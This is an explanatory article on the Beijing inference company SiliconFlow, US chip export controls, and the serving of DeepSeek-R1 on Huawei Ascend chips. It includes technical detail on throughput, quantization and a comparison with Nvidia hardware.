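# SiliconFlow and the serving of DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei Ascend chips

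## How SiliconFlow began, and the chips and rules it worked under, 2017 to 2024

SiliconFlow (硅基流动) is a Beijing company that runs other developers' AI models on rented chips and sells the output. Yuan Jinhui, a computer scientist who had worked at Microsoft, founded it in August 2023. On 1 February 2025, SiliconFlow and Huawei Cloud opened a public service running two models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, expecting that Chinese developers would struggle to replace them. Because the service ran commercially on Chinese chips, it was directly relevant to that expectation and brought SiliconFlow, which had about RMB 7 million in yearly revenue, into the debate on export controls.

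A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Developers first train a model by adjusting its parameters using large amounts of data. Running the trained model to answer users is called inference, and its cost recurs with every request. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the trained parameters so that others can run the models. An inference platform runs open-weight models on chips that it rents or owns and sells access online.

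Most figures on the company come from SiliconFlow's *Application Proof* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 30 June 2026. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the underlying accounts. The passages on technology and market rank come from the company itself or from a consultancy it hired.

### From topic models to OneFlow

Yuan received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2008 and worked at Microsoft in China from June 2013 to October 2016, where he led the development of LightLDA. *LightLDA* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a way to train very large topic models on a few machines. A topic model sorts the words in a collection of documents into themes, or topics. The program goes through the collection repeatedly, guessing the topic of each occurrence of a word and keeping a table of how often each word falls under each topic. With a million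 topics and a million distinct words, that table has a trillion entries, most of them zero.

Other teams had used up to thousands of machines for much smaller tables. LightLDA's sampling step took the same amount of computation however many topics there were. Each machine fetched the rows for a small set of words, processed every occurrence of those words in its current block of documents, and then fetched the next rows, so it never had to load the whole table at once. Eight machines trained the trillion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in 180 hours, and 24 machines did it in 60. In its filing, SiliconFlow calls LightLDA the fastest system of its kind in the world at the time. The paper compares whole systems using speeds that other teams had published for different hardware, but the gap is wide. LightLDA processed 50 million documents an hour on a 20-core machine, while Yahoo's system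 processed about 2 million an hour on an 8-core machine.

In January 2017 Yuan founded Beijing OneFlow Technology to build a deep learning framework, the software in which engineers write and train neural networks. The leading frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, dated from when most models fitted on one chip. For larger models, engineers had to arrange much of the traffic between chips by hand or add special-purpose libraries. In *OneFlow*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed that engineers only label how each array of numbers is laid out across the chips and let a compiler work out the rest. The three labels are split, broadcast (every chip holds a full copy) and partial value.

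Two chips can share the multiplication Y = XW, where X is the data and W the model's weights, in several ways. If each chip gets half the rows of X and a full copy of W, each computes half the rows of Y. This is data parallelism, the usual method for smaller models. If each chip gets all of X and half the columns of W, each computes half the columns of Y. This is model parallelism, used for models too big for one chip. The third label applies when X is split by columns and W by rows. Each chip then produces a full-sized but incomplete Y, and the true Y is the sum of the two. OneFlow can keep computing with these partial values and postpone the slow step of adding them across the network. If one operation's output is in a layout the next cannot use, the compiler inserts the necessary transfer. At run time, an operation starts only when its inputs have arrived and it has free memory for its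 output, which prevents a fast stage from producing more data than a slow one can handle.

Yuan and colleagues tested the framework on a cluster of 32 Nvidia V100 chips. It trained ResNet, a standard image model, 8 to 47 per cent faster at 16-bit precision than Nvidia-tuned versions of the rival frameworks. It also reproduced a well-known memory-saving technique in 300 lines of code, where the original had taken about 2,000. OneFlow was faster than Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for training large language models, although the two systems divided the work among chips in essentially the same way. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to kernel fusion, which merges several small steps on a chip into one, and OneFlow was already faster on a single device. The labels therefore chiefly saved programming effort, while much of the speed came from close tuning to the chip, a skill that carries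 over directly to inference.

### The sale of OneFlow and the founding of SiliconFlow

According to 创投日报's *AI Token工厂第一股要来了* (2026), an article in a Chinese venture-capital daily, OneFlow changed hands twice in 2023. In April, Light Years Beyond bought OneFlow with its own shares, and Yuan became a co-founder of the buyer, a large-language-model start-up set up by Wang Huiwen, who had co-founded the food-delivery company Meituan. In June, Wang stepped back for health reasons. Meituan then bought Light Years Beyond, and Yuan left to start a new company. The article was published three years after these events, and Yuan's official biography in the listing application lists only an unbroken period at OneFlow, from January 2017 to December 2023.

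Yuan registered the new company on 29 August 2023 and subscribed all of its RMB 1 million in capital, according to SiliconFlow's *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of the same application. Liu Juncheng, an engineer at OneFlow since 2018 and a co-author of the framework paper, joined as chief technology officer, and OneFlow's chief operating officer, Zhao Zhen, took the same post at SiliconFlow. The first funding round, that December, raised RMB 47.2 million and valued the company at RMB 280 million. Wang Huiwen put in RMB 5 million, so he and Yuan had evidently parted on good terms. SiliconFlow did not start out with OneFlow's intellectual property, but agreed to buy a portfolio of it in June 2026.

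Yuan's reasons for giving up training software are harder to document than the dates. In 2026, with hindsight, the company told investors it had seen from the start that cheap, efficient inference would become a bottleneck as applications multiplied. In *中国最大的独立生态词元供应商硅基流动递表港交所*, the Wallstreetcn reporter 王 placed the founding within the industry's shift from training to inference, which is the reporter's reading and not a statement by Yuan. The circumstances fit both accounts. Few organisations train large models, and by 2023 most of them had settled on PyTorch. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 that July, a month before Yuan registered the company, so anyone with enough chips could now offer a capable model to the public.

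### The business before DeepSeek-R1

SiliconFlow began with an inference engine, the software that schedules a model's computation on chips and largely determines the speed and cost of each token. According to the company's timeline, engineers had several open-weight models running in October 2023 and were working on scheduling and memory use. In November they added pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers of a model on different chips, and began work on quantization, which represents numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. In December they started developing plug-ins so the engine could run on different makes of chip.

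If the timeline is right, SiliconFlow was preparing for a mix of chips fourteen months before it put DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend. The timeline warrants some caution because it supports the company's case that it was already trading in 2023. SiliconFlow earned RMB 6,000 that year and had a strong reason to make those months look substantial.

SiliconFlow opened its public token service in May 2024. Customers generally buy credit in advance and spend it by the token, with separate prices for the text they send and the text they receive. In July the company added dedicated instances, which reserve computing capacity for one customer.

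DeepSeek released its V2 model in the same month that the token service opened, and SiliconFlow served it on Nvidia chips. The evidence for the hardware is an AI-generated digest printed with Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025). The digest identifies the chips as H100s, which Nvidia could not sell to China without a US licence, but doesn't give their location or owner. An AI-generated summary is weak evidence for such a specific claim, though it is much easier to accept that the service ran on Nvidia hardware of some kind.

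At the end of 2024 the platform had 127,133 registered users, of whom 57,431 had used the token service during the year and 2,455 had paid for it. In December it processed an average of 47.8 billion input and output tokens a day. Revenue for the year was RMB 7.3 million. Installing SiliconFlow's software in the data centres of 28 customers brought in RMB 6.3 million of this, while the whole public cloud business, including token sales, earned RMB 1.07 million. Dividing that public cloud revenue by December's tokens alone gives about RMB 0.72 per million tokens, so the average for the full year was lower.

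In 2024 SiliconFlow made a gross profit on installed software and a gross loss on its public cloud. 中新经纬's *“AI卖水人”拟上市* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the listing, gives the gross margins from the prospectus as 92.4 per cent for the software and minus 271.6 per cent for the cloud. For every yuan the cloud service earned, SiliconFlow spent about 3.7 on providing it, mostly on computing power. The company lost RMB 81.9 million that year after spending RMB 64.5 million on research and development. Judged by its income, it was a small software vendor that also ran an expensive public service. That service depended on rented chips, and US rules limited which ones Chinese data centres could buy.

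### The US chip rules in January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad limits on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. Its rule required a licence to send China any chip that both scored 4,800 or more for arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.

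The rule restricted only chips that passed both tests, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips. The H800, made for the Chinese market, matched the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links matter most in training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau closed the gap by dropping the test for links, so any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop sellers getting round the limit with many small, fast chips. Chips with scores from 2,400 were controlled if their density was 1.6 or more, and those with scores from 1,600 if it was 3.2 or more. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores just under 2,400 at a density of about 2.9.

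| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic score | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | No, from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Still allowed in January 2025 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed at 16 bits, but it has more memory and reads that memory faster. Generating an answer token by token depends heavily on memory, so the chip is a poor choice for training but a decent one for inference. The rules of January 2025 therefore left Chinese inference companies better supplied than their chips' arithmetic speed would suggest.

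On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips placed beside the processor in nearly every large AI chip. The new rule required a licence to send this memory to China as a separate part, even if it was made abroad with US technology. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a permitted processor, and the H20 stayed on sale. The burden fell on Chinese chip designers, who had been buying their memory mainly from South Korea. In mid-January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule extending chip licensing to most of the world, with compliance not required until May.

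Huawei had been under US restrictions since May 2019, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods and technology. In 2020 the department extended the requirement to chips made abroad for Huawei with US tools or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such tools, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying Huawei that September.

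### Ascend chips and their software

Ascend is a family of AI chips developed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. Huawei calls them NPUs, or neural processing units. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, released in 2019. For its successor, the 910B, Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which uses older equipment because export controls bar it from buying the newest machines. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, so the 910B is not clear proof of what Chinese factories can produce. The 910C combines two 910B-type processors in one package. Huawei was showing samples to customers in late 2024 and planned volume production for 2025.

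A chip of this kind needs software to run a model. Nvidia's is CUDA, released in 2007. It consists of a programming language for the chip, a compiler, and libraries of operators, the basic routines, such as matrix multiplication, that engineers use to build a model. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, which dates from 2018. Code written for one does not run on the other.

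CUDA's eleven-year lead matters because so much other software was built around it. PyTorch supports Nvidia chips directly and Ascend chips through an add-on that Huawei maintains. Researchers usually write a new technique for CUDA first, and someone then has to rewrite and retune it for CANN. Yuan's earlier project OneFlow, for example, contained about 10,000 lines of CUDA code, and all its published tests ran on Nvidia hardware.

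SiliconFlow's application lists the problems its engineers had when they moved models to Chinese chips: missing operators, code tied closely to other hardware, poorly optimised communication between chips, and limited support for low-precision arithmetic. The list covers several Chinese makes, not Ascend specifically, and comes from a company that sells a fix for these problems. Still, most of them are software faults, which engineers outside the chip maker can address.

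## The launch of DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei chips in February 2025

### The decision not to rent H800s

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. Yuan later told an interviewer that Liang had advised him, before DeepSeek became famous, to prepare at least 20 and ideally 80 H800 machines to serve V3. Yuan estimated that 80 machines would cost five to six million yuan a month, and he declined.

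"Machine" could mean a single chip or a server, which usually holds eight. Yuan's figure comes to 62,500 to 75,000 yuan per machine per month. For an eight-chip server, that is about $1.50 to $1.80 per chip per hour, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumed when it estimated V3's training cost. For a single chip, it would be $12 to $14, far above any normal rent. Liang was therefore almost certainly talking about servers, which would mean between 160 and 640 chips in all. V3 would not have fit on one server, because its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each and eight H800s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

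SiliconFlow could hardly afford the rent. Even 20 servers would have cost more each month than its public cloud had earned in all of 2024. The company had RMB 49.7 million in cash at the end of that year, according to its listing application, and renting 80 servers would have used that up in eight to ten months.

Sales of V3 were unlikely to cover the rent. DeepSeek was selling the model at an introductory price of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. At those prices, SiliconFlow would have had to sell roughly 80 to 200 billion V3 tokens a day just to pay the rent. Its entire platform was processing 47.8 billion a day, and few of its users paid. Yuan's refusal was reasonable given these numbers, but it left SiliconFlow without a large block of Nvidia chips when demand arrived a few weeks later.

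### Opening over the Lunar New Year

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a version of V3 trained further to write out its reasoning before it answers. Within days, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store, according to Asia Financial's *China’s Cloud Providers, Chipmakers, Rush to Use DeepSeek AI* (2025). DeepSeek restricted new registrations in late January, citing malicious attacks, and on 6 February it stopped selling credit to developers because it was short of servers. Since both models were open-weight, any company with enough chips could serve the customers DeepSeek was turning away.

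SiliconFlow turned to Huawei Cloud, which supplied computing power through its Ascend cloud service. SiliconFlow hosted R1 and V3 on its own platform and billed the users. The two models have the same structure and size, so most of the work of adapting one to Ascend chips also applied to the other. According to *Tech war* (Jiang, 2025), staff at the two companies worked through the Lunar New Year holiday and opened the service on 1 February, twelve days after R1 came out.

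According to Caixin's AI-generated digest, SiliconFlow moved from Nvidia to Ascend because of cost. This fits with Yuan's refusal to rent the H800s and with SiliconFlow's statement in its listing application that Chinese chips rent for much less than Nvidia-based systems. However, lower rent does not guarantee cheaper tokens, because a cheaper chip may also produce fewer of them.

The same digest has a timeline that seems to put V3 on Ascend in December 2024, two months before the launch. Three of its four entries use the release date of a DeepSeek model and add a note on the chips SiliconFlow used to serve it. The R1 entry is therefore dated January 2025, although the Ascend service for R1 opened in February. SiliconFlow dates its first deployment of either model on Chinese chips to February 2025, and Yuan's interview and Hu's 2026 profile of the company, *SiliconFlow does AI integration*,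 point to the same month. The December date most likely comes from V3's release, not its deployment on Ascend.

### Prices

At launch, SiliconFlow charged 4 yuan per million input tokens and 16 yuan per million output tokens for R1. For V3 it charged 1 yuan and 2 yuan, which Jiang describes as a discounted rate. The prices for both models matched DeepSeek's standard prices that day. DeepSeek's introductory rate for V3 ran until 8 February, after which it charged 2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output. DeepSeek charged less for input it had cached from a recent request, at 1 yuan per million tokens for R1.

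A user who sent R1 1,000 tokens and received 5,000 paid 0.004 yuan for the input and 0.08 yuan for the output, a total of 0.084 yuan, or a little over one US cent. Output made up 95 per cent of the bill, which is typical of a reasoning model because the provider charges for the reasoning as well as the answer. The same number of tokens on V3 cost 0.011 yuan.

TechRadar's *Nvidia out DeepSeek pairs with banned Chinese tech giant* describes these prices as far below those of Microsoft and Amazon, which had added DeepSeek's models to their clouds a few days earlier. But the article's Amazon example is the price of renting a whole server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A customer pays that price whether the server is busy or idle, so it is not directly comparable to a charge per token.

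The launch prices are also poor evidence of what it cost to run R1 on Ascend. SiliconFlow says in the application that it generally bases its prices on those of the model's developer, and its public cloud sold well below cost in 2024. It could therefore have matched DeepSeek's prices even if the Ascend chips were inefficient.

### The performance claim and the unnamed chip

Huawei Cloud announced that performance on Ascend matched that of "DeepSeek models run on global premium graphic processing units". It did not name those processors or explain how it measured performance. Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow did not publish the number of chips behind the service, the number of tokens each chip produced per second, the latency (how long a user waits for the first token and for each one after it), or the model's accuracy after quantization.

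Without those figures, nobody outside the two companies could check the claim. A provider can make text appear quickly on a slow chip by serving fewer users on it at once, but the provider then needs more chips and pays more per token. To rule this out, an outsider would need the output per chip at a stated latency. Accuracy was an open question because DeepSeek had published the weights in an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend chips of the time did not support. Engineers had to convert the weights to another format, and some conversions make a model's answers worse.

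A later speech from Huawei suggests that the company was still working to improve inference on its chips three months after it claimed parity on 1 February. At its annual conference in September 2025, Huawei (2025) said its research teams had worked from January to 30 April to make sure that inference on the 910B and 910C could keep up with customers' needs. This might refer to the total capacity of Huawei's cloud as much as to the speed of each chip.

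The speech covers both chips, and press reports disagree about which one SiliconFlow's service used. AleksandarK reports in *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference* that it used the 910B, citing the South China Morning Post. But Jiang's article in that newspaper states that Huawei and SiliconFlow did not specify the chips. AleksandarK also gives the price as 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, which appears to combine V3's input price with R1's input price, so the report does not copy its source carefully.

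The evidence that the launch used the 910C is no better. Wccftech's *DeepSeek R1 Is Reportedly Running Inference On Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chips* relies on a social media post and does not concern SiliconFlow's service. The launch more likely used the 910B, since Huawei was only showing samples of the 910C a few months earlier, but neither company has confirmed this.

### The surge and the limits on users

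By mid-February SiliconFlow was reporting more than three million users and about 100 billion tokens a day. *SiliconFlow Secures Pre-A Funding to Accelerate AI Infra Development* (Zhang, 2025) gives the same number of users but puts daily traffic only in the "billions". That is probably a loose translation of the Chinese figure, since the platform was already handling nearly 48 billion tokens a day in December.

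If the company's numbers are right, its user base grew about 24-fold in seven weeks while its traffic only doubled. Average daily use per registered user fell from about 376,000 tokens to about 33,000. Many of the new users probably signed up to try R1 and then didn't use it much. SiliconFlow was also limiting how much they could use.

According to SiliconFlow's user documentation from around that time, people who had not verified their identity could send 100 requests a day to R1 and V3. They could not top up their accounts, so all of them were using the service for free. Verified users had a higher limit, but it was fixed for these two models. On many of the platform's other paid models, customers could raise the limit by spending more each month or buying an upgrade. SiliconFlow was therefore turning down extra business from people who were willing to pay, which suggests that it was short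 of computing power.

The company also offered each model in two versions. Users could pay for the standard version with free credit from SiliconFlow, while the "Pro" version accepted only deposited money. For R1, the Pro version could generate up to 16,384 tokens per request and the standard version 8,192, a tight limit for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The documentation advises users who get certain server errors to try again later, because these errors usually mean the system is overloaded.

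Other providers had shortages too. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News reported on 12 February that nearly all the main cloud companies had announced an R1 service, but a full version that was not busy was still hard to find. The full version was the original R1, as opposed to the distilled versions, which were much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. These had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, so they needed far fewer chips, and some providers offered them under the R1 name.

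### The rush of similar services

Within two weeks of the launch, most of SiliconFlow's larger competitors had announced something similar.

| Date in 2025 | Company | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Huawei Cloud | Free access to a distilled R1 adapted to Ascend |
| 1 February | SiliconFlow and Huawei Cloud | R1 and V3 on Ascend, billed by the token |
| 2 February | Tencent Cloud | A way for developers to set up R1 in three minutes |
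| 3 February | Alibaba Cloud | One-click set-up of R1 and V3 |
| 3 February | Moore Threads and Hygon, chip makers | Support for R1 and V3 on their chips |
| 4 February | Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud company | DeepSeek models in several sizes |
| 11 February | Infinigence, an inference platform | R1 and V3 adapted to seven makes of Chinese chip |

Li's *Top Chinese cloud platforms rally behind DeepSeek* describes tools from Tencent and Alibaba that let customers install the models themselves. Moore Threads and Hygon announced that their hardware could run the models, but this did not mean that anyone was yet selling tokens generated on it. Baidu came closest to SiliconFlow's business. It put both models on its Qianfan platform and let users try them free until 18 February, so SiliconFlow's discounted V3 service was soon competing with a free one. Ganhuoku.cn, a minor Chinese website,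 reported an announcement from Volcano Engine, another competitor with far more computing power than SiliconFlow.

By 11 February more than 30 Chinese cloud providers and nearly 20 chip companies had announced support for DeepSeek, according to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news service. Its report suggests that they could move quickly because most large language models now share one basic design, the Transformer, so a chip maker needs far fewer operators than it did when models varied widely. This weakens the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA's large collection of software. The argument appeared in an article promoting Infinigence, which sells software for running models on many kinds of chip. It helps explain how a chip can run R1, but is less helpful in explaining how the chip can do so at a competitive speed.

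On 2 February, one day after the launch, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein called it a "watershed moment", Asia Financial reported. They argued that DeepSeek had shown that competitive models could run on China's "good enough" chips and so reduce the country's reliance on the most advanced American hardware. The service showed that R1 could run on Ascend chips for paying customers, but the companies had released no measurements, so the analysts could not have known how many Ascend chips were needed to match one Nvidia chip.

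SiliconFlow states in its listing application that it was the first to deploy R1 and V3 on Chinese chips, and that this was the industry's first successful use of such chips to sell tokens. Huawei had put a version of R1 on Ascend five days earlier, according to ahanova.pages.dev's *Huawei adds DeepSeek optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*, a repost of a news article. That version was distilled and free, so it does not contradict a claim about the full model or paid services. DeepSeek's instructions for running V3 had also directed users to a 16-bit version that Huawei's engineers had adapted to Ascend. V3 could therefore already run on the chip before February, but offering it to the public at scale was a much larger task.

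None of the competing announcements describes an earlier paid public service for the full R1 on Chinese chips, so SiliconFlow's claim holds in that narrower form. It shares the credit with Huawei Cloud, which owned the chips and launched the service jointly. The broader claim about the whole industry is much harder to accept, because it requires that no Chinese company had previously sold the output of any language model running on Chinese chips. SiliconFlow offers no evidence beyond its own statement.

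## How DeepSeek-R1 runs on Ascend chips, and how fast

Huawei Cloud gave no measurements with its launch claim in February 2025. In June, engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow published a detailed account of R1 running on Ascend, including its throughput, latency and accuracy. They tested it on CloudMatrix384, a machine that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, whereas the February service probably used the older 910B.

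### Why one server is too small

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. In each of these layers, a router picks eight of the 256 for each token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, because the router may pick any of the other experts for the next token.

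The weights take up about 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter and about 1,342 GB at 16 bits. A server with eight 64 GB Ascend chips has 512 GB, so the model doesn't fit on one server in either format. Two servers have 1,024 GB, which leaves about 353 GB free at 8 bits.

Much of that space goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens already read or written so that the chips do not have to recompute them. R1 compresses the cache to 576 numbers per token in each layer, or about 70 kilobytes per token across all layers at 16 bits per number. In principle, 353 GB could hold five million tokens, enough for about 1,200 conversations of 4,096 tokens. The real capacity is lower because the inference engine needs working memory and some ways of splitting the model across chips duplicate the cache.

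Deployment guides are consistent with this calculation. China Telecom's cloud company, 天翼云, tells customers to use at least two such servers for the 8-bit version and four for the 16-bit version. Three servers would hold the 16-bit weights with 194 GB to spare, but the model's 256 experts don't divide evenly among 24 chips, as they do among the 32 chips in four servers. One server with eight 910C chips, which have 128 GB each, is enough for the 8-bit version, according to *DeepSeek R1*, a 2026 manual for the open-source inference engine vLLM.

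Neither the 910B nor the 910C can compute with the floating-point format of DeepSeek's weights, so engineers had to expand the weights to 16 bits. They then compressed them to 8-bit integers, which takes seven to eight hours according to Modelers' guide for Ascend users, *DeepSeek在昇腾上的模型部署* (26 February 2025). A provider that skipped the compression needed twice as many servers for each copy of the model.

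Dividing the experts among chips creates a lot of traffic between them. In each of the 58 expert layers, the chips must send every token to its eight chosen experts (dispatch), then bring the results back and add them up (combine). That makes 116 exchanges per model step, and no chip can start the next layer until its results have arrived.

### The design published in June 2025

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on speed. Thirty-six of its 46 authors worked at Huawei, and the other ten, including chief technology officer Liu Juncheng, worked at SiliconFlow. SiliconFlow optimised the inference engine together with Huawei and implemented the conversion to 8-bit integers. Huawei supplied the machine, its network and the caching service.

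A CloudMatrix384 fills 16 racks and contains 384 Ascend chips and 192 ordinary processors. In a conventional cluster, data moves about ten times faster inside a server than between servers. Huawei's network, the Unified Bus, nearly removes that difference. According to Zuo and colleagues, sending data between servers reduces bandwidth by less than 3 per cent and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

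In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. In decode, it writes the answer token by token, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights and cache from memory. If both stages share a chip, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers, so the engineers assigned 96 chips to prefill, in six groups of 16, and 160 to decode, in a single group.

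A third pool, made from the servers' ordinary memory, stores caches for reuse. If a prompt begins with text that the system has already processed, the prefill chips fetch the stored cache. Reusing half of each prompt cut the wait for the first token by 34 per cent, and reusing 90 per cent cut it by 59 per cent. R1 benefits less than most models in long conversations because its reasoning is usually removed before the next turn. This shifts the position of the answer that followed the reasoning, which makes the cache for that answer invalid.

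The decode group uses wide expert parallelism. It has 320 processors, or dies, two in each 910C, and each die holds one expert per layer. Of these dies, 256 hold the distinct experts, 32 hold copies of the shared expert, and 32 hold spare copies to relieve busy experts. DeepSeek's own service spreads decode over 144 Nvidia H800s, with three experts on each.

With one expert per die, each die reads few weights from memory in each layer and can use them for many customers at once. In the main test, the group worked on 15,360 answers at the same time. Since the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, each expert handled about 480 of those answers on average in every layer. In a small service with a few dozen users, an expert's weights would be read for only one or two tokens.

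Ascend chips usually send data to each other through a copying engine that is slow to start. The engineers instead had each chip's cores write directly into another chip's memory. They also converted each token's data to 8-bit values before sending it, which reduced the message from 14 to 7.5 kilobytes.

With experts on 256 dies, dispatch took 152 microseconds and combine took 149 on CloudMatrix384. DeepSeek's library for the H800 took 194 and 360 microseconds at the same scale. Over 58 layers, that adds up to about 17 milliseconds per step on CloudMatrix384 and 32 on the H800s if communication doesn't overlap with computation. In practice, both systems avoid part of this delay by splitting the work in two and computing one half while sending data for the other.

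**Conversion to 8-bit integers.** An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so engineers choose a step size for each group of numbers and round each number to the nearest step. If the largest number in a group is 2.54, a step of 0.02 covers the range, and 0.32 is stored exactly. If the group also contains an outlier of 25.4, the step grows to 0.2, and 0.32 is rounded to 0.4. Outliers cause less of this error in floating-point formats because their steps are finer near zero.

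SiliconFlow's method spreads such outliers over neighbouring values before rounding, then searches for the scales that change each layer's output least. It uses a separate scale for each token's data and for each output channel of the weights. Sensitive parts, such as some of the routing, stay at 16 or 32 bits. The method needs no retraining, and the search happens before the model goes into service.

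### Throughput, latency and accuracy

For prefill, Zuo and colleagues gave each chip 16,384 tokens at a time, in prompts of 4,096 tokens. Each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load on the experts. The paper states no latency limit for the test. Judging by the time that caching saved, users would have waited about 2.5 seconds for the first token without it.

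For decode, the engineers set a limit on the average time between one token of an answer and the next. These results are for 4,096-token prompts and 256-token answers:

| Limit per token | Measured time per token | Answers in progress per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 49.4 ms | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24.6 ms | 24 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 14.9 ms | 8 | 538 |

Throughput is the number of answers in progress divided by the time per token, so 96 divided by 0.0494 seconds gives 1,943 tokens per second. Moving from the 50 ms limit to the 15 ms limit cuts the time for a 5,000-token answer from about four minutes to 75 seconds, but the provider needs 3.6 times as many chips for the same total output.

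The decode figures also depend on multi-token prediction, in which R1 guesses an extra token at each step and then checks it. The engineers assumed that 70 per cent of guesses were right, which yields 1.7 tokens per step. With 96 answers per chip, the extra work made each step about 44 per cent longer, so the net gain was about 18 per cent. If fewer than 44 per cent of guesses had been right, the feature would have slowed the system down. Huawei later reported that 70 to 90 per cent were right on most workloads, so the assumption was reasonable.

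To check accuracy, the engineers tested the 8-bit Ascend version and DeepSeek's official service on the same 16 benchmarks. The Ascend version scored lower on 11 and higher on five. Its largest loss was 0.73 points, on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, and its largest gain was 2.13 points, on a Chinese exam benchmark. It scored 78.96 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 78.12 for the official service. Any loss of accuracy from quantization was too small to matter for most uses.

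That result answers the accuracy question for the June software, but the February service may have used an earlier conversion. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1’s Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* describes an 8-bit R1 running on the older 910B servers and claims in its title to fully reproduce DeepSeek's published results. This suggests that the older chip did not prevent accurate results.

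### The comparison with Nvidia

Zuo and colleagues used published figures for Nvidia chips rather than running R1 on those chips themselves. The figures came from DeepSeek, which uses H800s, and from the developers of SGLang, an open-source inference engine, who used H100s. The team then divided each chip's throughput by its rated computing power in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second.

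| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Prefill per TFLOPS | Decode, tokens per second per chip | Decode per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100, SGLang test | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek test | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| H800, DeepSeek live service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |

In decode, the 910C produced 11 per cent fewer tokens than the H100 but 17 per cent more per TFLOPS. The ranking changes because the calculation uses about 1,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits for the 910C and about 1,980 for the Nvidia chips, which raises the 910C's score by nearly a third relative to theirs.

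Throughput per TFLOPS measures how well software uses a chip's arithmetic units, so it is a fair test of the engineers' work. It is a poor way to compare chips for decode, which depends heavily on memory speed. Nvidia's H20 would score very well on this measure because it has fast memory and very little arithmetic power. A provider deciding which chip to rent needs to know each chip's throughput and price.

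The conditions also differ. DeepSeek's live figures are averages over real traffic, which is harder to serve than uniform test prompts, so CloudMatrix384's lead over them is weak evidence. The SGLang decode test had a latency of 55.6 ms per token and 128 answers in progress per chip, both of which favour throughput. In prefill, DeepSeek's own H800 test result was better than the measured Ascend result, even per TFLOPS, and CloudMatrix384 led only on the projected figure. Overall, a 910C in this machine probably came within about 10 to 30 per cent of a well-tuned H100 or H800 on R1. That is a strong result for Huawei, although engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow ran the test.

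Power consumption is a clearer weakness. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the machine draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a newer system with 72 chips, and 2.5 times as much per unit of 16-bit computing performance. The table in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* has slightly lower ratios, based on 559 kilowatts for CloudMatrix384 and 145 for the Nvidia system.

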